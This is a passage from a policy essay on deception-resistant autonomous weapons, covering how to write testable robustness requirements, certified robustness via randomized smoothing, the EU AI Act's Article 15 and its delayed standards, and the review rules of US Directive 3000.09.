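"Control" in step 5 could mean several things. On the strictest reading, a person must approve each attack as it happens. This also assumes that an approver will be reachable, well informed and quick enough, and that waiting for approval does less harm than the errors it prevents. If all 100 weapons in the example met the decoy, and reviewers independently caught 90% of the errors, about 10 wrong attacks would remain. If the reviewers all relied on the same corrupted data, all 100 wrong attacks might still happen. Scharre favours live approval wherever communications allow it, but accepts that people are too slow to approve every shot against a salvo of missiles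 and that an enemy may jam the link.

Commanders can instead set limits before launch on where a weapon may go, for how long, against what and in what numbers. The HARM's short flight is a limit of this kind. Such limits don't need a radio link, but they do require commanders to foresee where an error would do little harm. They also have to hold when the weapon is deceived. A boundary that the weapon checks by satellite navigation can fail if the enemy spoofs the signal, but no false signal can extend the burn of a motor that has fuel for only a few minutes. If the army in the example launched 10 weapons at a time and inspected the results before launching more, the shared flaw could cause at most 10 wrong attacks before someone had a chance to notice. Limits are a particularly direct answer to premise 3 because they cap the damage even if nobody recognizes the decoy in time.

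A third group of authors emphasises better engineering. Zhang and colleagues recommend retraining models quickly after an attack and combining different kinds of sensor, since a patch that hides a vehicle from a camera won't hide it from radar. People's role in their scheme is mainly to watch for patterns of failure. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) focuses on protection through the design of the wider system and process, and Harvard's Belfer Center proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes in 2019.

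The engineering answer depends on defenders finding and fixing flaws fast enough to reduce the risk to a tolerable level, such as that of a human-controlled weapon. One of RAND's own examples gives some reason for caution. In 2018 an experimental Uber car with three kinds of sensor killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Although nobody was trying to deceive the car's software, it changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision and discarded the record of her movements each time. Defenders could also vary the software. If the army in the example divided its fleet among five different models, a decoy that fooled only one of them would affect 20 weapons instead of 100, but adversarial inputs often work on models other than the one they were designed for.

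Prohibition needs the strongest additional premise. Its supporters must show that, for some class of weapons, no combination of approval, limits and engineering makes the risk acceptable, and that giving up the weapon would be less harmful than keeping it. Perrow thought that some hazardous technologies met this test. Scharre recommends applying it to autonomous weapons but does not call for a ban. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* calls for one, but it presents the danger of very fast friendly fire as a reason for militaries to keep humans involved, then discusses strategic dangers such as surprise attacks on nuclear forces.

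## What makes a robustness requirement testable, with civilian AI rules as a benchmark

How much human control a weapon needs depends partly on how well it resists deception. Someone has to measure that, and the measurement settles little unless the weapon could have failed. A requirement that a weapon can fail has six elements:

1. a named threat, including what the opponent knows and can afford
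2. a measure, which is the quantity the testers record
3. a threshold that separates a pass from a fail
4. a test method that another team could repeat
5. an assessor who decides whether the weapon has passed
6. a consequence of failure

A requirement can be somewhat useful without all six. For example, a named threat and a measure let a buyer compare two weapons. But without a threshold the buyer can't say that both are too easy to fool, and without a consequence the army can field them anyway.

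### Turning an aim into a requirement

The specification for a drone that patrols roads and attacks mobile missile launchers might require only that it "shall be robust". These launchers look much like lorries. If the drone attacks a lorry that someone has fitted with a rack of drainpipes to resemble a launcher, its maker can reply that the drone is robust in general and that the specification didn't cover this kind of decoy.

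A requirement that names the threat removes that excuse. It could, for example, assume that the enemy has a copy of the drone's software and can alter lorries with any paint, covers, panels and frames that two people can fit in a day. Jamming and false navigation signals would need separate requirements.

Testers could measure how often the drone starts an attack when it passes over an altered lorry. A drone that never attacked would get a perfect score, so they also have to measure the share of real launchers it attacks in the same conditions. The thresholds might be less than 1% of passes over altered lorries and at least 90% of launchers.

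The testers compile a catalogue of alterations. For each pass they draw one at random, along with a height, a direction and a time of day. They fly 300 passes over altered lorries, mixed with passes over launchers. The assessor is a test centre whose staff don't answer to the officer who runs the drone programme, because that officer has an interest in avoiding delay. If the drone attacks even one lorry, it can't enter service until its maker has changed it and it has passed a new set of trials with fresh draws.

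The numbers are invented, and a general might reasonably want different ones. But the general and the maker would then be arguing about a figure that the drone could fail to meet.

### What 300 passes without an error can show

If the drone attacks an altered lorry with probability *p* on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance of no wrong attacks in *n* passes is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. A drone with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore get through the test less than 5% of the time, so 300 error-free passes put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free passes.

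The test can also reject a good drone. One with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would still make at least one mistake in 300 passes about 26% of the time. Testers who wanted to allow one mistake and keep the same confidence would need 473 passes. These figures also assume that the passes are independent. If the testers flew all 300 passes over the same lorry on one sunny afternoon, they would learn little about other lorries or about rain.

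Even a well-run test supports the 1% limit only for conditions like those the testers sampled, and an enemy doesn't choose alterations at random. Suppose one alteration in every 1,000 in the catalogue always fools the drone and the rest never do. The average error rate is 0.1%, well within the limit, and there is a 74% chance that 300 random draws will miss every alteration that works. But an enemy who finds one can put it on every lorry, and the drone will then be fooled every time, even though its average error rate over the catalogue is still 0.1%.

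By the same formula, an enemy that tried 3,000 random alterations on a copy of the software would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. Some that worked on the copy would fail outdoors, as RAND's printed patches did, but the enemy needs only one that doesn't. The enemy might also use something that isn't in the catalogue, and the trials provide no direct evidence about that.

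More random passes won't solve this problem, because they only measure the same average more precisely. The requirement needs a second test in which a red team chooses the alterations. The team might get a copy of the software, four weeks and a fixed budget to produce ten alterations. The test centre would fly 30 passes against each, and the drone would fail if any one alteration fooled it twice. This would be much closer to what an enemy would do. However, passing this test would show only that this team had not found a serious weakness with those resources, and no formula converts that result into a failure rate in war.

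### Measures for the model inside the weapon

Full trials with a weapon are expensive, so developers first measure the model on its own, usually with stored images. The simplest measure is ordinary accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered the images. The attack success rate is usually the share of the model's originally correct labels that the attack turns into errors.

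Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack makes it get 200 of those 800 wrong. Ordinary accuracy is 80%, accuracy under attack is 60% and the attack success rate is 25%. *Robustness* could then be reported as either 60% or 75%. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) defines "empirical robustness" as one minus the attack success rate, which would be 75% here. The paper warns that this figure has a different denominator from its certified accuracy, which also counts inputs the model got wrong before any attack. A contract that required "75% robustness" without defining it would let the supplier choose whichever calculation gave the higher figure.

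These measures also treat all errors alike. The drone could kill a driver if it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, whereas the reverse mistake wastes a flight. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) make the same point with civilian examples in *Lost in Vagueness*. A video filter for children should block harmful videos even if it also blocks some good ones, and a shop might accept false alarms from a system that catches most thieves.

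Accuracy under attack depends on the strength of the attack. Many attack programs follow the slope of the loss, the model's error score, towards a worse answer. Some defences hid or scrambled the slope without removing the errors, so these programs failed and the models scored well. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how stronger attacks then showed that these scores were inflated, and how AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks, became a standard test. A standard test makes results comparable, but designers know which attacks it contains. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore best read as an upper limit that a better attacker may lower.

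### What a certificate covers

Certified robustness gives a proven lower limit instead. For large models, the main way to get one is randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than this radius can alter the answer:

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>B</sub>))

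Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that the model gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability of the runner-up. Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 90% and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 10%, then *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The radius *R* grows with the noise and with the model's consistency, but strong noise also makes images harder to recognise.

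The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a change of size 1.0 could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each on the usual 0-to-255 scale. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method correctly labelled and certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The stronger noise needed for the largest radius cut ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. A painted panel that altered 1,000 pixels by 100 levels each would make a change of about 12, four times the largest radius.

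*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) varies the strength of the noise from image to image, which improved results on ImageNet by 17.1% at a radius of 1.0. The guarantee still holds only at a confidence level that the tester chooses in advance, because software has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct, and a larger radius wouldn't change that. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a useless classifier that returns the same label for every input and would earn a certificate for all of them. An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, so if the drone mistakes a disguised lorry for a launcher, a certificate may show only that it will keep making the mistake. Certified accuracy deals with part of this problem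 by counting only correct answers, but testers can calculate it only where they know the right answer, and a drone over enemy territory has no such answer to check against. The usual certificates also don't cover rotated images or poisoned training data.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a useful benchmark because it makes robustness a legal duty and explicitly mentions adversarial examples. The duty, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, in policing and as a safety component of many regulated products. Other parts of the act provide for assessors and penalties.

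| Element | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| Threat | Data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws, but no description of the attacker's knowledge or resources |
| Measure | The provider must declare accuracy and the metrics used for it; no matching duty for robustness |
| Threshold | "An appropriate level" |
| Test method | None; the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods |
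| Assessor | The provider itself or an outside body, depending on the system |
| Consequence | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

The act is therefore fairly specific about who is responsible for a failure, but doesn't define failure. It lists attacks, but requires providers to include measures against them only "where appropriate". Providers must also declare accuracy, but they could meet this duty with a figure for unaltered inputs and publish nothing about performance under attack.

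Other assessments agree about the gap. Tamponi and colleagues write that the article sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings and want their legal analysis to inform standards and measurement methods that would address them. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, separates yes-or-no checks from those that need judgement in context, and puts the thoroughness of robustness testing and the strength of security in the second group.

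This vagueness is justified because no single error rate would suit both a program that sorts job applications and one that reads brain scans. Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system, and that a tester has to decide which part of its performance must stay stable and under which changes. They propose general standards for common terms and principles, more specific ones for each field, and a shared collection of tests that experts keep up to date.

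The same reasoning applies to military policy. A document that covers every weapon can't sensibly set one error rate for all of them, but it could require a named official to set a rate for each weapon before trials begin, and forbid approval of any weapon that exceeds its rate. The policy would then produce testable requirements without containing any numbers, which it may not do if it only requires "appropriate" robustness.

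### Late standards and postponed rules

The EU plans to provide the missing detail through harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. If a company follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the deadlines of April and August 2025 both passed without them. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to save time, under which a draft that does well in public consultation can skip the final vote, with any comments left for the next version. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others are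 still in development, including one on evaluating computer vision that Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists as a draft.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, cites the late standards among its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As of the end of 2026, no company has to comply with Article 15 yet. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the amendments mostly bought time, and thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems.

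The amended law also lets a company keep selling a type of system that reached the market before the relevant date, without meeting the new rules, unless its design changes significantly. This exemption is reasonable for products whose hazards stay the same, but it suits adversarial robustness poorly because attackers can discover new methods even when a product's design hasn't changed.

CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to support the paragraph of Article 15 that lists the attacks. Public consultation on it ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the German standards body. The draft has clauses on selecting relevant attacks, designing tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria, so it covers several elements that Article 15 lacks. But the chapter on testing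 is only about four pages long and has to serve every kind of high-risk system, so providers will probably have to choose most of the numbers themselves. They may also replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with an alternative that they justify in their documentation.

The draft's definitions matter to anyone who wants to apply it to weapons. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". A lorry carrying a rack of drainpipes is unlikely to meet that definition, but it might fall under the draft's broader term, "model evasion", which covers attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

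International standards aren't much more specific. When Tamponi and colleagues wrote in late 2025, the only international robustness standard the EU had adopted was ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on the robustness of neural networks. They call it highly generic. It surveys assessment methods and lists possible metrics, but describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system could do. A further part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, should add tests and metrics. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one document could cover the range of uses, and note that the series covers only neural networks.

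### Aviation's numbers

When certifying large airliners, European and American regulators accept a failure that would destroy the aircraft only if it is expected about once per billion flight hours or less often. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure to demonstrate this directly. Regulators therefore combine tests with design analysis, backup systems and checks on how engineers developed each part.

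This approach is hard to apply to a trained model, because nobody can trace each of its answers to a written specification. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the EU Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the model will operate, then show that the training data represent those conditions and that the model remains stable when inputs are abnormal. The safety assessment of the particular aircraft system determines the required performance. In effect, the applicant and the regulator agree on thresholds case by case, which is close to what Tamponi and colleagues want for other fields.

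Article 15 doesn't apply directly to civil aircraft, and the Digital Omnibus doesn't change that. The Commission must instead take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. Aviation's one-in-a-billion failure limit is also a poor model for resisting deception. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because nobody times its failures to do the most harm. No comparable data exist for how often an enemy will find a disguise that works, so nobody could show that a system met an equally precise limit on deception.

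### Whether the same approach would suit weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover weapons. Article 2(3), quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, excludes systems that companies sell, or others use, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The July amendments didn't change this paragraph. The boundary is not entirely clear, because the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed" for such purposes, while the law also refers to use. An army that modified a civilian drone and used it only in combat would therefore seem to be exempt, although nobody designed the drone for war.

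*Recital 24* in the act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exclusion on the division of powers between the EU and its members and on the view that public international law is a better framework for military AI. Neither reason implies that testing weapons against deception is impractical.

One obvious practical objection is secrecy. If a navy announced that its gun ignored 99% of chaff clouds at two miles but only 80% at half a mile, an enemy would know how close to fire the chaff. Cullen and colleagues raise a similar concern about certificates, which reveal where errors can and can't be, and recommend showing them only to trusted users. But a threshold can be secret and still bind the people who know it. A ministry could classify the numbers and publish who sets them, who runs the tests and what happens after a failure. Outsiders would then have to take the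 result on trust, which is a bigger problem for a treaty, under which states want to check on each other, than for an internal order.

Weapons also face better-equipped opponents than most civilian products, and an enemy state could capture a drone and spend months building decoys tailored to it. Designers may tune the drone to pass the official catalogue, and each round of tuning would make the test less informative. Assessors can respond by changing the red team, keeping some alterations secret from the maker, and testing again when the enemy's methods change. The draft European standard already has a clause on which events during a product's life should trigger new tests. But frequent retesting would be expensive, and in wartime an army might have to choose between using a drone with outdated test results and going without it.

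The most serious objection to a strict threshold is that not firing can be dangerous. A civilian system can often stop or hand an uncertain decision to a person, but a ship's gun that holds its fire may let a missile through. Suppose a gun on one setting fires at 1% of chaff clouds but misses 20% of missiles, and on another fires at 10% of chaff clouds but misses only 2% of missiles. In crowded waters during a tense peace, a captain would probably want the first setting. Under heavy attack with no friendly ships nearby, the second would be much safer for the crew. A single limit on firing at decoys would be wrong in one of these situations. This is a reason to set separate limits for each type of mission, and to limit missed missiles as well. The captain can't choose sensibly between the settings unless someone has measured both rates.

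The AI Act imposes more duties on systems that pose greater risks, and Tamponi and colleagues would tolerate less deviation where errors are more dangerous. By that logic, a weapon should face a stricter test than software that sorts job applications. Defence ministries are also better placed than most civilian regulators to run such a test. They own test ranges, employ people who know how enemies use decoys, and can refuse to buy a weapon that fails. Because they buy one weapon at a time for a known purpose, they have less excuse than the EU's legislators for requiring only "an appropriate level" of robustness.

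## Unintended engagements in US Directive 3000.09

Since 2012, the US military's Directive 3000.09 has set out what officials must check before they develop or field weapons with autonomous functions. Scharre led the group that drafted the first edition, and later annotated the second edition line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). When the second edition was released in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote it, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). It kept the basic structure of the first edition, but several revisions affect how the department deals with enemies who try to deceive its weapons.

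### Failure and acceptable risk

The directive's stated purpose is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Under its glossary, a weapon that loses an intended function has failed, even if enemy jamming, spoofing or decoys caused it. Weapons programme managers therefore can't excuse an attack on the wrong target by saying the enemy tricked the weapon.

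In 2023 the US Department of Defense added a sentence to the directive explaining what minimising failure means. Officials have to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". They don't have to reach the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. This is reasonable, since holding fire has its own dangers. But the glossary doesn't specify an acceptable level or who should set it, although another paragraph makes the department's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk.

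The definition of an unintended engagement also changed. The 2012 version defined it as force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The current version defines it as force "against" people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Human Rights Watch fears that this leaves out unintended harm from attacks on intended targets. A Pentagon official replied at a briefing that the aim was to broaden the definition. The official's argument is stronger, since both versions also count unacceptable collateral damage, and the new one includes shots that miss. The new definition also seems to cover a missile that a drone mistakenly fires at a dummy tank, because no commander meant to attack a dummy. It is less clear whether it applies when the dummy fools the operator into selecting it as the target.

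An enemy may deliberately try to cause an unintended engagement. After the White House ordered an update of the directive, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning that a foreign power might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. A country hosting American forces might then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. The enemy may need to succeed only once, and it could choose when to act.

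### The safeguards against enemy action

Paragraph 1.2.a first requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. It then calls for tests, training and tactics that give "sufficient confidence" in how the weapon will behave. The weapon should function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and be robust enough to minimise failures. It should also complete engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

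That last rule is the closest the directive comes to requiring a live human decision, but a weapon can always comply by stopping instead. The rule also does little against deception. A decoy inside the permitted area doesn't trigger it, since the weapon can attack the decoy on time and in the right place. A weapon that has strayed outside its area also won't stop if spoofed satellite signals show it as still inside. The rule works better against jamming, because a weapon can usually detect that it has lost a signal.

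Paragraph 2.9.b(4) deals with deception more directly by requiring the armed services and other developers to use "robust AI" in any weapon that contains AI, so that the weapon is resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The requirement goes beyond protection against intrusion, but it sets no measure of robustness or minimum standard. The glossary refers readers to the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway for the meaning of "robust AI".

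A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon weapons and other projects that use AI do not always closely follow the department's guidance on AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The surveyed projects included work on target recognition and on countering camouflage, where resistance to deception is especially important.

Section 4 of the directive adds two senior reviews for some autonomous weapons. Before formal development, a weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that the design and intended use account for risks to non-targets and that the planned tests cover possible enemy actions. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces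 the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials then verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that someone will monitor it for changes in its surroundings and data, and that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough.

If the officials refuse, the weapon can't go ahead. The reviews therefore supply two of the six elements of a testable requirement, an assessor and a consequence, but not a threshold. Testers must assess how the weapon performs against an enemy, but Section 4 doesn't specify how well it has to perform. It also doesn't require anyone to decide before the trials which decoys to try and how many errors are too many.

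### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

People often describe the directive as if it required a person to stay in the loop because machines can be deceived. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Just Security gives a milder version, presenting the requirement for appropriate human judgment as the department's way of addressing risks such as hacking and unintended engagements, but noting that operators need not be in constant control.

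The directive's text does not support the official's account. The phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it, and Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional. The department does use the phrase for nuclear weapons, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Horowitz illustrates human judgment with a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force, an operator launches the missile, and nobody can overrule it afterwards. Horowitz considers this compatible with the directive. But if an enemy aircraft then released a decoy that fooled the missile, no human could correct the mistake. The only protection would be how well the missile had been tested and how carefully people had chosen where to fire it.

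The example is harder to reconcile with the department's ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 edition incorporates. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The directive doesn't specify whether this applies to a missile already launched, which might disable itself, or only means that commanders can stop launching more of them.

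The layout of paragraph 1.2.a suggests that robustness makes human judgment possible, whereas the common reading is that human judgment compensates for a lack of robustness. The requirements for testing and robustness are sub-points of the sentence about human judgment, perhaps because a commander can't make an informed decision to launch a weapon that may not behave as expected. Another paragraph requires the services to make sure that commanders and operators understand a weapon's limitations, including those that result from enemy action. The text states neither view outright, but its safeguards against spoofing are mostly testing, design and review, and none is live human approval.

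The common reading has some basis in how the reviews work. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is exempt from both reviews, so a programme manager who wants to avoid the extra scrutiny has a reason to keep a person in the loop.

### Exemptions and the waiver

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. Three other uses are exempt from the senior reviews:

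- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against urgent or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack

All three may target only equipment, not people. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and use robust AI. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or unguided munitions at all.

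The exemption for defending ships covers the Phalanx, the type of gun that hit USS Missouri in 1991. Horowitz argues that existing procedures are enough for defensive weapons, and writes that navy crews have used the Phalanx safely for decades, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. This account omits the Missouri incident, in which chaff may have fooled the gun. The speed of a missile attack is a good reason to let a gun fire without approval for each shot, but a weaker reason to skip a review held years earlier. It also doesn't make the gun harder to deceive.

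The 2023 edition widened these exemptions. The previous edition exempted only weapons on the ship or vehicle they defended, or at the base, so according to Scharre, people were close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The supervisor can now be elsewhere, connected by a network. Breaking Defense points out that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and nobody is on site. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, or kill people if the weapon fires in error.

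The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is also new, and it isn't limited to urgent or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon to protect itself, which could fight enemy tanks if it wandered near them. Counting tanks as equipment, however, ignores the people inside.

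The deputy secretary of defence can waive a required senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the US Department of Defense's 2012 edition, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, and it could not cover the legal review. Any one of four officials can now make the request, and the waiver paragraph no longer excludes the legal review from waivers. That omission probably matters little, since another paragraph still requires a legal review. The duties to test the weapon and use robust AI also still apply after a waiver. But a waiver removes the check by senior officials that someone has fulfilled those duties, when the pressure to skip steps is greatest. The Congressional Research Service notes that, under the defence authorisation act for 2026, the department must notify Congress of any waiver.

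### Enemy action in the 2012 and 2023 editions

Both editions list the same enemy actions as causes of failure. Most of the differences concern what officials have to do about them.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising failure | Not defined | Reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" |
| Opponent in tests | "Adaptive adversaries" | The same, "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
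| Result of testing | "Ensure" that weapons perform | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Outside interference | "Loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "Unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| AI | No specific duty | Must be robust, so that the weapon resists adversarial attacks and spoofing |
| Approved weapons | No explicit rule on new countermeasures | New review of modified versions if expected countermeasures differ substantially |
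| After fielding | Tests after changes to the weapon | Also monitoring for changes in its surroundings and data |

Human Rights Watch and Scharre agree that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than the earlier "ensure". However, no test can provide the guarantee that "ensure" implied. The new phrase is more realistic, but harder to enforce until someone specifies an error rate and how much confidence in it is sufficient.

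The word "practicable" could help by steering testers towards decoys that an enemy could really build, instead of changes to individual pixels that might never work outdoors. But it could also give testers an excuse to leave out a new method because nobody has yet shown that it works in the field.

Human Rights Watch also criticises the removal of "control" from several passages, because it thinks control includes both a mental judgment and the physical act of stopping a weapon. A Pentagon official said the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. In these passages, though, the 2012 text was about losing control to an outsider. A jammer or a decoy can disrupt a weapon without taking control of it, so "interfering with the operation" covers more of what an enemy might do. The department did drop one direct limit on autonomy, a rule on what semi-autonomous weapons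 aboard uncrewed craft may do when they lose communications.

### When an approved weapon meets a new decoy

Suppose a drone that uses AI to choose its own targets has passed both senior reviews. It hunts mobile missile launchers, and its testers tried it against lorries disguised with paint, covers and panels. In the second month of a war, the enemy starts fitting lorries with racks of drainpipes, and the drone attacks three of these lorries.

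The drone won't stop by itself, because it is still within its permitted area and time. An operator who notices the mistake and has a working link may be able to switch it off. The directive requires clear procedures for doing so, but it doesn't require anyone to be watching the drone.

The combatant commander, who leads American forces in the region, has to use the drone consistently with its design, testing and approval, and with appropriate care under the law of war. Since nobody tested it against drainpipes, the commander has good reason to ground it or keep it away from roads civilians use. But the directive doesn't expressly require either, and a commander who urgently needs the drone could argue that the approval covered disguised lorries in general.

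The service that owns the drone, say the Air Force, must monitor for changes in conditions. It must work with the department's research and testing chiefs to find out whether the drone needs more tests. If engineers retrain the software, they must test the new version too. The directive sets no deadline for this correction, although the reviewers should already have seen proof that such corrections can be made fast enough.

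It is less clear whether the senior officials have to review the drone again. The directive requires a new review for "modified versions" of an approved weapon if, for example, their algorithms or the expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. A retrained drone is a modified version, so the Air Force would have to consider whether the difference is substantial. It could ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 edition created, but the group only advises. If the difference is substantial, the drone needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

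If the Air Force does not modify the drone, a literal reading of the rule requires no new review. Scharre, who calls the rule "particularly consequential", also describes it as applying to modified versions of approved weapons. This would be perverse, since a repaired drone could face more scrutiny than one known to attack lorries. The commander's duties and the monitoring requirement reduce the danger. The department could remove the problem by requiring a new review whenever the countermeasures in use fall outside those the reviewers considered, even if the weapon is unchanged.

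### Criticism and defence of the 2023 edition

Human Rights Watch, writing with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, calls the directive an inadequate response to the risks it acknowledges. They object mainly that it bans nothing. Senior officials can approve a weapon that targets people, and the deputy secretary can waive their review. The directive also doesn't define an "appropriate" level of human judgment or establish who decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that target people or that work without meaningful human control. It thinks the right level of risk for these weapons may require that they never engage targets.

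Horowitz agrees that the directive bans nothing, but considers this a strength. He describes the senior review as a simple checklist of requirements that any weapon should meet, such as that it works and that troops can use it lawfully. He thinks the greater danger is that officials wrongly believe the directive forbids autonomous weapons or requires a human in the loop, and so fail to develop weapons the country needs. He also expects the reviews to make troops more willing to trust the weapons that pass. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the clearer procedure seemed meant as a "green light" for commanders and project managers.

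Scharre's commentary is more mixed. He welcomes the duty to consider risks to non-targets and concludes that the new geographic limits rule out weapons unbounded in time and space, but he regards the waiver as an escape clause from the whole approval process.

The value of the reviews depends on whether they stop weapons that are too easy to deceive, and there is no public evidence that they have. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to go through the senior review. Before the 2023 rewrite, FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Horowitz had confirmed this. The department has since become less open. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Congress now requires a yearly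 report, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed, so legislators may learn more than the public.

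## US testing rules and the order to revise the directive

Directive 3000.09 gives several officials tasks that could produce a limit on how often a weapon may mistake a decoy for a real target, though the directive sets no such limit itself. If they did these tasks in enough detail, the directive's loose wording would matter much less.

### Who is supposed to set the numbers

The under secretary for research and engineering, the department's research chief, has the most to do. Paragraph 2.3.b comes closest to setting a pass mark, since it has the research chief oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. But the phrase appears in a sentence about research priorities, next to the development of new test methods. The paragraph sets no deadline for the thresholds and doesn't bar a weapon that misses one from entering service.

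Paragraph 2.3.c is firmer and calls for "concrete, testable requirements", but only for the "non-AI elements" of a weapon. In the drone that hunts missile launchers, these include the engine, the warhead and the radio, but not the software that distinguishes launchers from lorries, which is the part an enemy would most want to fool.

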